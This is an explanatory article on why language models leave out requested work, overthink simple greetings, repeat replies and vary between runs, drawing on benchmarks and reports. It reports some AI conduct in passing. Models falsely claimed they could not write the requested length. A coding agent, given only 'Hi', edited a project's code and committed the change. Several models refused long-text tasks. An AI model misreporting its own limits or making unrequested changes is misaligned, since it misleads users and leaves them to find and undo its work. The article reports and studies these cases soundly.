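Researchers sometimes remove truncated replies before they compare models. Lee and Kang excluded every reply that reached their limit of 7,168 tokens. This was reasonable, because a reply cut off inside a code block would otherwise count as a failure to close the block. They also excluded few replies, keeping 19,128 of the 19,440 in the main test.

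Discarding replies does more harm when some models run out of tokens much more often than others. Gao and colleagues counted a run without code as a failure, but they also calculated each model's score from only the runs that produced code:

| Model | Runs that reached the limit (of 500) | Runs without code | Score, all runs | Score, runs with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 9 | 90.4% | 92.1% |
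| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11 | 10 | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 | 20 | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 150 | 35 | 66.8% | 71.8% |

Qwen3.8-27B ranks below Luna when all runs count, but above it when runs without code are left out. The ranking that counts all runs is more useful to someone choosing between the two, because a run that produces no program has failed whatever the reason. Leaving out runs without code also raises Claude Fable 5's score, but six of its nine such runs were safety refusals.

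Truncation affects some questions more than others. Of GPT-5.2's 136 empty replies to Žatuchin's questions, 64 were about health technology. Removing them left 186 of the 250 replies for that industry and underrepresented the questions that need long answers. Counting the empty replies as ordinary answers causes a different error, because an empty reply doesn't show whether the model would have named a particular brand. Doing so raised the share of GPT-5.2's answers that named no brand from 2.0% to 12.5%, on average across the five industries.

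Keeping partial text can be just as misleading. Software rated how positive the answers about company reputations were on a scale from −1 to 1, and the scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini differed by 0.511. But most of Gemini's stored answers were little more than an opening clause. When Žatuchin cut GPT-5.2's answers to the same length, the gap shrank to 0.043.

Cutting all replies to the same length is a reasonable way to compare their style or tone. In the study's main analysis, Žatuchin tested whether software could identify a system from one answer, using only the first 800 characters of each. Otherwise the software might have recognised Gemini simply by its unfinished sentences. This method can't be used to compare completeness because it cuts off the endings.

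### Does a larger limit help?

A larger token limit helps when the model would have finished soon after reaching the old limit. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, GPT-5.2 returned no empty replies to the questions about company reputations. This is only suggestive, because the earlier empty replies came from different questions.

Raising the token limit does little for replies that aren't approaching an end. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, studied versions of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, that they had trained to write at different lengths. When they doubled the limit from 32,000 tokens to 64,000, the truncation rate hardly changed, because most replies that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second.

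That model is small and dates from 2025, but Qwen3.8-27B behaved much the same. Of the 150 runs that reached 128,000 tokens, 124 also reached 250,000, so nearly doubling the limit allowed only 26 more runs to finish. The model's score rose from 66.8% to 70.0%, while the cost of one pass through the 100 problems rose from $18.95 to $26.95.

A developer can test whether the output limit is too low by doubling it and rerunning a sample of the requests whose answers were cut off. If most of them finish, the old limit was too low. If most are cut off again, the model is probably looping or reasoning without reaching a conclusion, and raising the limit further will mainly increase the cost.

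Training can make a model's reasoning shorter. Nohara and colleagues tried several methods that favour shorter correct answers. On the AIME 2024 mathematics test, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with answers averaging about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens for the version without a penalty. But too strong a penalty lowered accuracy, and the best length varied from test to test. On the harder AIME 2025, two of the three models kept improving as their answers grew longer.

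Another approach is to divide the work among several calls to the same model. In Gao and colleagues' system, one call plans the work and others carry out single steps, saving their notes and code to shared files. If a call reaches the limit partway through a step, another call summarises its unfinished reasoning so that the work isn't lost. With Qwen3.8-27B, 108 of 3,235 calls still reached the limit, but every run produced some code, and the score rose from 66.8% to 92.4%. The cost rose to $47.82 per pass. The system solved 28 of the 35 cases that had previously produced no code, which accounts for 5.6 of the 25.6 percentage points gained. The other 20 points came from better solutions in cases that had already produced code.

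## Why do models leave out part of what was asked?

Many incomplete replies end normally and stay well within the output limit. What they lack is usually one of four things:

- An answer to one of the questions. The hotel's chatbot covers breakfast and parking but leaves out the dogs.
- Respect for a condition. Someone asks for five vegetarian dinners that cost less than £30 in total, and the plan ignores the budget.
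- The work itself. Someone asks for a finished program and gets an outline, or a comment marking where the rest of the code should go.
- A caveat that the answer needs. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, reports that the open model Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard deadline for a Self Assessment tax return without asking what legal form the charity took. The legal form determines which return is due, and when.

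People can catch a skipped question by rereading their own message, but they can't notice that a caveat is missing if they have never heard of it. When ten experts checked answers to scholarly questions for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten found incomplete answers without being asked to look for them. Some of these answers looked plausible but were unusable in practice.

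Models also overlook omissions when they review answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reviewed answer keys that the researchers had altered. It caught 71% of the wrong entries they had added but only 10% of the correct entries they had deleted. After a correction for false alarms, a frontier model also caught a larger share of the additions than of the deletions, though the size of the gap was different.

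### Small risks add up

If a model handles each part of a request 95% of the time, and failures on different parts are independent, it will handle all five parts of a five-part request 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and all ten parts of a ten-part request 60% of the time.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether failures on different conditions are independent. Fifteen models wrote short texts under one to twelve conditions, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs" or a ban on one letter of the alphabet, and a program checked each condition. The correlation between failures on two conditions averaged 0.067, where 0 means no association, so multiplying the chances of meeting each condition gives a fair approximation of the chance of meeting them all. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met 79.8% of the individual conditions but met all of them in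 only 64.2% of its replies. With seven conditions, more than half of its replies failed at least one.

The averages across models are harder to interpret. When given eight conditions, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If every model had the same 41% chance of meeting each condition independently, they would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The full successes probably came mostly from a few strong models.

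These conditions were also much harder than a question about dogs. When given only one condition, models met it just 70.7% of the time, though some failures were near misses, such as writing 48 words instead of 50. Asking the models to plan first didn't help. They could handle one or two more conditions when they were allowed to correct their replies, or when the best of five replies was taken.

Models can meet far more conditions when each one is simple. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. Given 500 words, the best model included 68%. Most errors were omissions rather than variants such as "accountable" for "accountability". Arize repeated the test in 2026, in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, and found that newer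 models included all 500. With longer lists, GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, but it published its code and data.

GPT-5.5 came first in both tests, so the kind of condition must explain why it struggled with seven conditions in one and easily handled thousands in the other. The model can satisfy a required word by writing it once, and nothing it writes later can undo that, but a banned letter at any point spoils the reply. Vasileva likewise found that as the number of conditions grew, compliance fell most for those the model must track throughout the text. Even a report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still leaves out about 50.

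Requests from real applications mix easy and hard conditions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several tests of such requests, including two from 2025. In AgentIF, the best model fully met fewer than 30% of long instructions taken from agent applications. In AdvancedIF, GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of expert-written conversations, which had up to 20 criteria each. Pass rates on both tests depend heavily on how the replies are checked. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions at once, in which a model acting as grader passed 65.7% of the replies and a program passed 21.3%.

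### The GPT-4 "laziness" complaints

In November 2023, people began to complain that GPT-4 had become lazy. One user wrote in a 28 November post, quoted by Digital Trends, that GPT-4 had responded that a file was too long to convert and had written only the first three lines of a table. Programmers got comments such as "…add logic here…" where they expected code.

OpenAI (2023) replied on 8 December from ChatGPT's account on X. It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change wasn't intentional, and that it was looking into a fix. In a second post, reprinted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI added that the model hadn't changed itself, but that only some prompts may have been affected and such problems could take a long time to notice. These posts do not rule out the 11 November update as the cause, since the post about the three-line table came more than two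 weeks after that update.

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI announced a new preview version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce cases where the model "doesn't complete a task" (OpenAI, 2024, *New embedding models and API updates*). In early February, OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*).

The makers of Aider, a coding assistant, built a test to provoke this behaviour, using 89 tasks that involved restructuring Python code. According to Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, the November version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote placeholder comments in 12 of them. When Aider asked the same model for edits as unified diffs, a standard format that lists the lines to remove and add, that number fell to about a third. The format software asks for can therefore affect how much of the work a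 model does.

Aider's test did not confirm OpenAI's fix. The January version did worse on the test than the November one, according to *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor. The test's 89 tasks were chosen to provoke placeholders, so the results can't establish how often ordinary users saw them, before or after the fix.

Small open models had similar faults. One tester gave ten models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a set of 200 prompts and judged whether each reply was competent and whether it dealt with every part of the request. Some replies gave an outline of an article instead of the article. Posts on how to put out a small fire often failed to mention that the type of fire and the type of extinguisher both matter. In a story about a secretary extorting money from a chief executive, the roles reversed halfway through. These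 examples illustrate omission but don't show how common it is now, because the models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and only one person rated the replies.

### Long texts and long lists

Requests for long texts often produce short ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models for texts of between 16 and 8,192 words. When the request was for an exact length, they scored each reply by its relative deviation d from that length:

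- If the text is too short, d is negative and the score is 100 × e^(5d).
- If the text is too long, d is positive and the score is 100 × e^(−2d).

A text scores 37 if it is 20% too short and 67 if it is 20% too long. No model consistently scored above 40 on requests for 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, models refused the task, stopped early or otherwise avoided it, for instance by giving an outline, in more than 10% of replies on average.

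Most of the models fell far short of their advertised output limits, so truncation can't explain the short texts. Part of the problem is that models track the length of their own output poorly. When Zhang and colleagues asked each model for the word count of its own text, the models tended to overestimate the length of long texts. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the length it had been asked for, regardless of how much it had written.

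Sometimes a model can write the requested length but doesn't by default. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis and got 326 words. When they added an instruction to be exhaustive and made sampling slightly more random, they got 988. When asked for eight items, GPT-4o listed only five, and the extra instruction made that reply slightly shorter. The study used only three prompts and models that are now old, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it.

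Models rarely drop items from moderately long lists. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on processing many items in one request. The models left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, and almost all of those runs had 500 items or more. Three of the models sometimes acknowledged stopping early, but in fewer than a fifth of the cases.

### What the person needed but didn't ask for

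In medicine, omissions far outnumber wrong statements. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested models on medical consultations and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of these errors were failures to recommend something appropriate; *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) puts their share at more than 80%. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

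*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) found the same pattern in 29 of 30 models. During the work-up, when doctors investigate a suspected cancer, the models omitted 33.4% of the decisions they should have made and got 0.3% wrong. The gap is partly due to the method, because a rubric that lists every necessary decision counts every omission. Even so, an omission can leave a patient unaware of a necessary test.

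### Brevity against completeness

A longer reply has room for more caveats, but it can also make the one that matters easy to miss. CitizenQuery-UK, a test from the Open Data Institute and its partners, is relevant to this trade-off. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, into 22,066 questions with expected answers. The questions cover subjects such as benefits, tax and childcare, and imitate how people write on internet forums.

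They put up to 7,355 of the questions to each of 11 models. Software split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. If the expected answer has K facts and the reply makes N claims, of which S are supported, then:

- precision P is S/N;
- recall R is S/K, capped at 1;
- the score is 2PR/(P + R).

A reply therefore loses points both for missing facts and for adding unsupported claims.

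All 11 models gave replies with more claims than the expected answers, from 5.4 extra claims per reply for Gemini 3 Flash to 16.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku also had the highest average score, 0.87, although its longest replies contained tables and repeated or loosely related information. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that long replies often made key facts hard to find.

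Haiku's score of 0.87 looks too high for replies of that length. Suppose an expected answer has 10 facts and a reply makes 27 claims. If the reply states each fact once and nothing else in it is supported, its precision is 10/27, or 37%, and its score is 0.54. A score of 0.87 would require about 21 of the 27 claims to count as supported, which is twice the number of facts in the expected answer. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, probably accepted many claims that the expected answer didn't contain, or counted the same fact several times. Either way, the score penalises long replies less than its designers intended.

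The Open Data Institute summarised another finding as "when we make it say less, it sometimes gets more things wrong". The experiment didn't include an instruction to be brief, however. Majithia and colleagues showed each model three sample questions with answers in the concise style of gov.uk, and six of the 11 models then made fewer claims:

| Model | Extra claims, no samples | Extra claims, with samples | Score, no samples | Score, with samples |
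|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.6 | 15.9 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 0.810 | 0.820 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.8 | 10.2 | 0.797 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 5.0 | 0.842 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.815 | 0.803 |

Of the six models that made fewer claims after seeing the samples, five scored lower, by 0.6 to 4.5 points out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored 1 point higher. Of the five that made more claims, four scored higher and OpenAI's o3 scored lower. This fits the idea that saying less makes replies somewhat less complete, but the samples may have changed more than the replies' length. The combined score also doesn't distinguish leaving out a fact from getting it wrong.

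The same request for brevity can shorten some models' replies much more than others'. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) asked models for brief answers, in some tests just a letter and one sentence of explanation. The median reply fell by 60% for large models, from 197 tokens to 78, but by only 15% for small models.

It is harder to measure whether the lost text mattered. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) tested a method that gives each reply a target length. An automatic grader found requested information missing from 22.9% of the shortened replies, compared with 12.6% of ordinary ones. But the grader's judgments matched people's poorly (kappa of 0.26), and people who read 24 of the shortened replies judged none incomplete.

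Brevity can also make replies look more accurate than they are, because a reply with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), models answered from supplied documents, and a grader scored how well the documents supported each answer. Concise answers averaged 0.82 and verbose ones 0.64. After a statistical adjustment for length, concise answers scored 0.71 and verbose ones 0.82.

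### What causes omissions?

Training data affects how much a model writes. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared models that answer questions about images and found that a model trained on selected data gave shorter answers. Refusals accounted for at most 1.8% of the difference in length. Zhang and colleagues found that a base model also refused requests for long texts, so later training to act as an assistant can't be the only source of those refusals. Training data can also reduce omissions. Kutomanov describes a project, RECAST, in which extra training on requests with many requirements made models better at following them.

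Rewards during training matter too, though there is better evidence that changing them reduces omissions than that they cause omissions. The AdvancedIF team rewarded Llama 4 Maverick only when a reply met every criterion, which raised its score by 6.7 points. Nohara and colleagues found that length penalties shorten a model's reasoning, while rubrics like HealthBench's tend to favour longer replies, so rewards could make omissions more or less common. If the people or models who grade replies during training overlook omissions as often as the reviewer in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* did, an incomplete reply would receive nearly the same reward as a complete one. This is a plausible explanation for omissions, but it hasn't been tested.

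The complaint about the three-line table blamed safety training. *IatroBench* (2026) gives this idea little support. It scored how harmful six models' medical replies could be through omissions and through wrong advice, and omissions scored higher for all six. Before the test, it ranked Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 as the models with the most safety training. Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, and GPT-5.2 scored 1.13, while Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, 2.28. However, Opus also scored the replies, which may have favored it, and the models differ in ability as well as in safety training.

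The suspicion that companies shorten replies to save money has the weakest evidence. Shorter replies do cost less to produce, and a developer can easily impose them, as Anthropic did with a word limit in its coding tool Claude Code. But a financial motive doesn't prove that any particular omission was meant to save money, and OpenAI denied changing GPT-4 on purpose. A model's stated limits don't settle the matter either. When Arize asked for a report containing 4,000 given words, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped early and cited the "practical response limits of this interface", although in other runs it completed reports with even more words. Zhang and colleagues also found model output that falsely claimed the model couldn't write a text of the requested length.

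## Why can a simple greeting go wrong?

Some models handle a simple greeting badly, even though it contains no task and so leaves them little to omit. Developers train reasoning models on problems that have answers and reward the models for finding those answers. A model trained this way may treat "Hi" as a problem or look for one to solve.

A model may respond to a simple greeting with pages of reasoning before a one-line reply, or start working on a task that nobody gave it. Some models give the same reply twice. Others continue the person's text instead of answering it, mainly when the model is a base model or the chat template is wrong.

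### Long reasoning before a short reply

Willison (2025) reports in *Saying “hi” to Microsoft’s Phi-4-reasoning* that he sent "hi" to a small open reasoning model that Microsoft had just released. The model wrote 56 sentences of reasoning and then a one-line greeting. It concluded five times that a greeting needs no disclaimer about medical, legal, financial or political matters. It also drafted its reply about nine times, although the first draft, "Hello! How can I help you?", would have been fine.

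The system prompt probably explains part of this. Ollama, the program Willison used to run the model, supplies a prompt with instructions to work through a cycle of analysis, reflection and "backtracing", and then to solve "the following question", which here was "hi". But the prompt has no rule about adding disclaimers or keeping guidelines secret, both of which the model kept citing. Willison guesses that the secrecy rule came from training. The disclaimers may have too, since Microsoft trained the model on safety examples as well as mathematics, science and coding.

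Willison sent the same message to Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. It wrote ten sentences of reasoning, and none when he added a command that turns reasoning off. The greetings were almost identical in all three cases, so the extra reasoning didn't improve them. The comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the system prompt. But Willison got a result similar to Phi-4's from an NVIDIA coding model, so the problem wasn't confined to Microsoft's models.

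Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Phi 4 responses to a simple "Hi" with 56 thoughts*. He called it a problem on simple tasks but intentional on complex ones, and said he planned to address it. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model in the family, which Microsoft trained on a mixture of data so that it could respond directly to simpler tasks.

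OlympicCoder-7B did even worse with "Hello". In *It seems to overthink*, the user sm54 posted its output of more than a thousand words on Hugging Face. The model repeatedly wrote that the user was supposed to ask a question. It raised the possibility that the person had made a mistake or was testing it, and at one point wrote that the greeting was the question. It finally wrote a suitable greeting twice. A member of Open R1, the project behind the model, replied that it was "not really trained for anything except competitive programming problems".

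### Measuring overthinking on easy prompts

Researchers call unnecessarily long reasoning "overthinking". *DyCon* (2026) found that in three models, the correct answer typically first appeared within the first third to half of the reasoning. Some of the remaining reasoning may still be useful, because a model has no answer key and may need to check its work. But *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one when they keep reasoning.

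*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) measures overthinking by counting tokens, including those used for reasoning. For each question, it takes the average length of a model's answers and subtracts the length of the shortest correct answer from any of the paper's models. It then averages these differences over all questions. If a model averages 1,000 tokens on a question and the shortest correct answer has 50, the difference for that question is 950.

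On three sets of hard problems, eight non-reasoning models scored between 90 and 1,755, and five reasoning models scored between 3,698 and 11,248. The measure makes models that are quickly wrong look better than they are, because the average includes their incorrect answers.

Existing tests had few easy questions, so Pu and colleagues wrote 500 of their own, called DUMB500. The set has four parts: basic mathematics such as arithmetic, simple programming, short writing tasks, and chat. The chat part includes greetings, messages such as "Can you see this?", and questions such as whether water is wet.

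The researchers scored math answers against known solutions and programs with automated tests. For chat and writing, GPT-4o graded each reply against a rubric, and the score was the share of criteria met. Every reply had to include the essential information and get straight to the point. A greeting also had to sound natural and human.

Longer answers were no more accurate in mathematics, and in the other three parts, models that wrote more tended to score lower. Gemma-2-9B, a non-reasoning model, averaged 64 tokens and scored 0.93, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 6,712 tokens and scored 0.67. The problem wasn't limited to reasoning models, since the non-reasoning Llama-3.1-8B averaged 9,402 tokens and scored 0.49.

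The scoring explains part of this pattern, because the rubric for chat and writing directly penalises long replies. Long outputs may also have distorted the grader's scores. GPT-4o gave QwQ-32B's outputs 0.70 when it received only the beginning and 0.49 when it received only the end. Pu and colleagues consider such effects probably negligible, which is true of most of their models but hard to accept for QwQ-32B.

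### Cutting the waste

ThoughtTerminator, the method that Pu and colleagues propose, requires no retraining. It works in three steps:

1. A language model estimates how hard the question is, and software converts the estimate into a token budget.
2. While the model reasons, the software regularly inserts a message with the number of tokens used and the number left. It stops the model as soon as a final answer appears.
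3. If the budget runs out first, the software inserts a message that time is up and forces the model to give an answer.

The method removed at least three quarters of the excess tokens for all five reasoning models:

| Model | Excess tokens, before | Excess tokens, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,698 | 693 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 11,248 | 1,021 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
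| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 4,262 | 882 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 4,001 | 948 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 5,755 | 1,148 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The two weakest models became more accurate, but the two strongest lost 12 and 14 percentage points. Someone who already has a strong model therefore gives up considerable accuracy for the saving.

The reminders seem to help. On the easy mathematics questions, the smallest DeepSeek model averaged 3,570 tokens and 58% accuracy without intervention. With ThoughtTerminator, it averaged 447 tokens and 67% accuracy. When the software cut it off at the deadline without warning, the model averaged 377 tokens and only 37% accuracy.

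Pu and colleagues didn't test the method on greetings, and it might not suit them. It waits for text labelled as a final answer, which a greeting doesn't need. It also instructs the model to answer "the following question", much like the system prompt that preceded Phi-4's 56 sentences.

Developers can also train a model to reason less on easy problems, as *CODA* (2026) does. In its example from a school-level arithmetic test, the retrained model went directly to the required calculation, while a model trained in the ordinary way often restated the problem and elaborated on irrelevant details.

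### Questions with something missing

Reasoning models have a similar difficulty with questions that can't be answered because a fact is missing. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies these questions. The simplest example asks for the value of *a* with no other information. DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens about it and answered 2.

For a larger test, they took 582 school mathematics problems and removed one necessary number from each. A good reply would point out the gap and either decline to answer or ask for the number. The table gives the average length of replies to the original and altered problems, and how often each model responded properly to the altered ones:

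| Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, number missing | Proper responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (non-reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Reasoning models generally wrote two to four times as much when the number was missing. Most also responded properly less often than GPT-4o, though o1 did so more often.

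The models usually detected the problem. In 95.5% of its responses, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question could be solved, on average at about the second step of its reasoning. It then reread the question, guessed what the person meant, tried out assumptions, and usually answered anyway. OlympicCoder did much the same with "Hello". It repeatedly drafted a suitable reply and then returned to the missing question. The similarity suggests a common cause, but Fan and colleagues didn't test greetings.

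The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers without limiting length. They didn't test this directly, but they found that the habit is easy to train into another model. After they trained a non-reasoning model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it wrote longer answers to both complete and incomplete problems and less often declined to answer.

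More recent models also accept flawed questions, and extra reasoning doesn't necessarily help. On a test of nonsensical questions, GPT-5.5 objected to about 45% and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, objected to about 35%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026).

### Models that adjust their own effort

Some newer models decide for each message whether to reason at all, which should solve the greeting problem. Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* explains that the developer chooses an effort level for Claude, which then decides within that level how much reasoning a request needs. At medium effort, the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the model "might skip thinking for simple queries", and at low effort it skips reasoning on simple tasks. The guide includes no measurements for greetings.

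Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B also has adjustable reasoning effort, but it defaults to the highest level. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) reports that, when asked to draw a circle, the model reasoned for several minutes about palettes and moving rings, then produced an elaborate animation. Willison recommends starting with low effort or none. Reasoning did help with a harder request, for a tool that draws boxes on photographs. The version made without reasoning put the boxes in the wrong place.

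The most direct evidence on greetings comes from agents. For Quesma's *Tokenflation when hi triggers 33 tool calls*, an evaluation firm placed 14 models in a small software project with one change not yet saved to its version history and sent each model "Hi" five times. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 averaged two tool calls (actions such as running a command), and Claude Fable 5 averaged three. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 24 calls and 49 seconds per greeting.

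In one run, Sonnet made 33 calls. It read the project's files, ran the program, searched the whole file system for a task, edited the code and committed the change to the project's history. This kind of failure does the most damage of all the failures with greetings, because someone has to notice the change and undo it.

Eight of the 70 greeting runs failed, including three of five for Claude Haiku 4.5, which got stuck exploring until time ran out. When Quesma instead sent "commit", an ordinary instruction to save the change, all 70 runs succeeded. When it sent "WTF", which suggests that something is wrong but not what, 21 of 70 failed.

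These figures don't apply to ordinary chat. A coding agent's harness sets the model up to do work, and even the models that made the fewest calls made two. Five runs per model are also too few for a reliable ranking. But the same models in the same project worked properly when the message contained a task, so the missing task must explain much of the difference.

### Replies that appear twice

A model can also give a sensible opening reply and then repeat it. In *Regression*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that this happened in about 12% of conversations with an app that used GPT-5.5. It happened almost entirely on the first turn, when the model had only a short message to respond to. The figure comes from one developer's app, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 repeats itself elsewhere.

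The developer also tested a prompt that was especially prone to the fault. GPT-5.5 repeated its whole reply in 20 of 30 runs and part of it in another six, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so in 30 runs each. Doubled replies were billed for roughly 130 to 258 tokens, compared with 77 to 93 for normal ones, which suggests that the model generated the second copy and it wasn't just a display error.

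Telling the model in the system prompt that the reply must appear exactly once didn't help. With that rule, 10 of 15 replies were doubled, compared with 8 of 15 without it. An instruction in the opening message to write the reply once and then stop worked better, with one full repeat and five partial ones in 15 runs. Lowering the reasoning effort cut full repeats from 18 of 30 to 9 of 30. Software can delete an exact copy fairly easily, but a partial repeat is harder to remove without losing something the person needs.

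Earlier models had similar faults. *Intermittent Multiple Responses in Single Output with gpt-5.2-chat-latest* describes single replies from GPT-5.2 that contained two to four similar answers. In *Multiple Similar Messages in Single ResponsesAPI Response*, about GPT-4.5, a user suggested that the model had failed to produce its end-of-turn token, or that OpenAI's service had missed it. An OpenAI engineer asked for an example that reproduced the fault. In the GPT-5.5 thread, a moderator alerted OpenAI's team, but nobody from the company explained the cause.

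## Why does the same question get different answers?

GPT-5.5 gave doubled replies in some runs and normal ones in others, although the developer's prompt never changed. Most models' answers vary from run to run, though usually less noticeably. This is partly because the software picks each token partly at random, and because the arithmetic behind the choice can come out slightly differently depending on how busy the server is. In a consumer product, the model may also receive search results and details about the user along with the question, which can change from one request to the next.

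### Random sampling

The probabilities from which the software draws each token come from scores that the model gives to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The sum runs over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. For any two tokens, the ratio of their probabilities is e^(g/T), where g is the gap between their scores and T is the temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore increases the leading token's advantage.

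Suppose someone asks whether emotional advertising makes people more likely to buy. The only plausible first tokens are "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" scores 1 higher.

| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | Chance that two people get different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.01% |

A lower temperature makes the answer more repeatable but not more likely to be right. If the correct answer is "No", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the share of correct answers from 27% to 12%.

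On an easy question, the right token usually leads by much more than 1. With a lead of 5 at temperature 1, the wrong token has a 0.7% chance of being chosen, so someone who asks 100 times has a 49% chance of seeing it at least once.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. So it failed at least once on about one question in 13, though it may have got some of those wrong every time.

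Each token also affects the ones after it, because the model's output becomes part of its input. A reply that begins with "Yes" will probably go on to list reasons why emotional advertising works, and one that begins with "No", reasons why it doesn't. A difference in one randomly drawn token can therefore lead to replies with almost nothing in common.

Two runs can diverge at many points in a long reply. If they have a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each step, they have a 37% chance of staying identical for 100 tokens and a 5% chance for 300. Many of these differences affect only the wording.

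### Different answers at temperature 0

The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. The same input often still produces different replies, even though the software no longer draws tokens at random.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the terms. For example, a computer using standard arithmetic gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, because it rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰, but it gets 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰).

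On a busy server, the order of addition can change from one run to the next:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because its chips work more efficiently on many requests at once.
2. To calculate the tokens' scores, the chips add up long series of numbers. They often split a series into parts, add up each part separately and combine the results. The software decides how to split it partly by the size of the batch.
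3. A different split means a different order of addition, and so slightly different scores.
4. This usually changes nothing, because one token is clearly ahead. But if the top two are almost level, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token.

The size of the batch a request is processed in can affect the answer, but the text of the other requests in the batch doesn't. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) tested this by keeping one request fixed while changing the text of the others, which never affected the fixed one.

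*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, popularized the explanation that answers differ because the load on the server, and with it the batch size, varies unpredictably. Many engineers had blamed the way chips work in parallel, with different parts of a calculation finishing in an unpredictable order. Horace He and colleagues (2025) replied in the post that a model generating text typically uses no operations whose result depends on which part finishes first. They added that the same variation occurs on servers without graphics chips.

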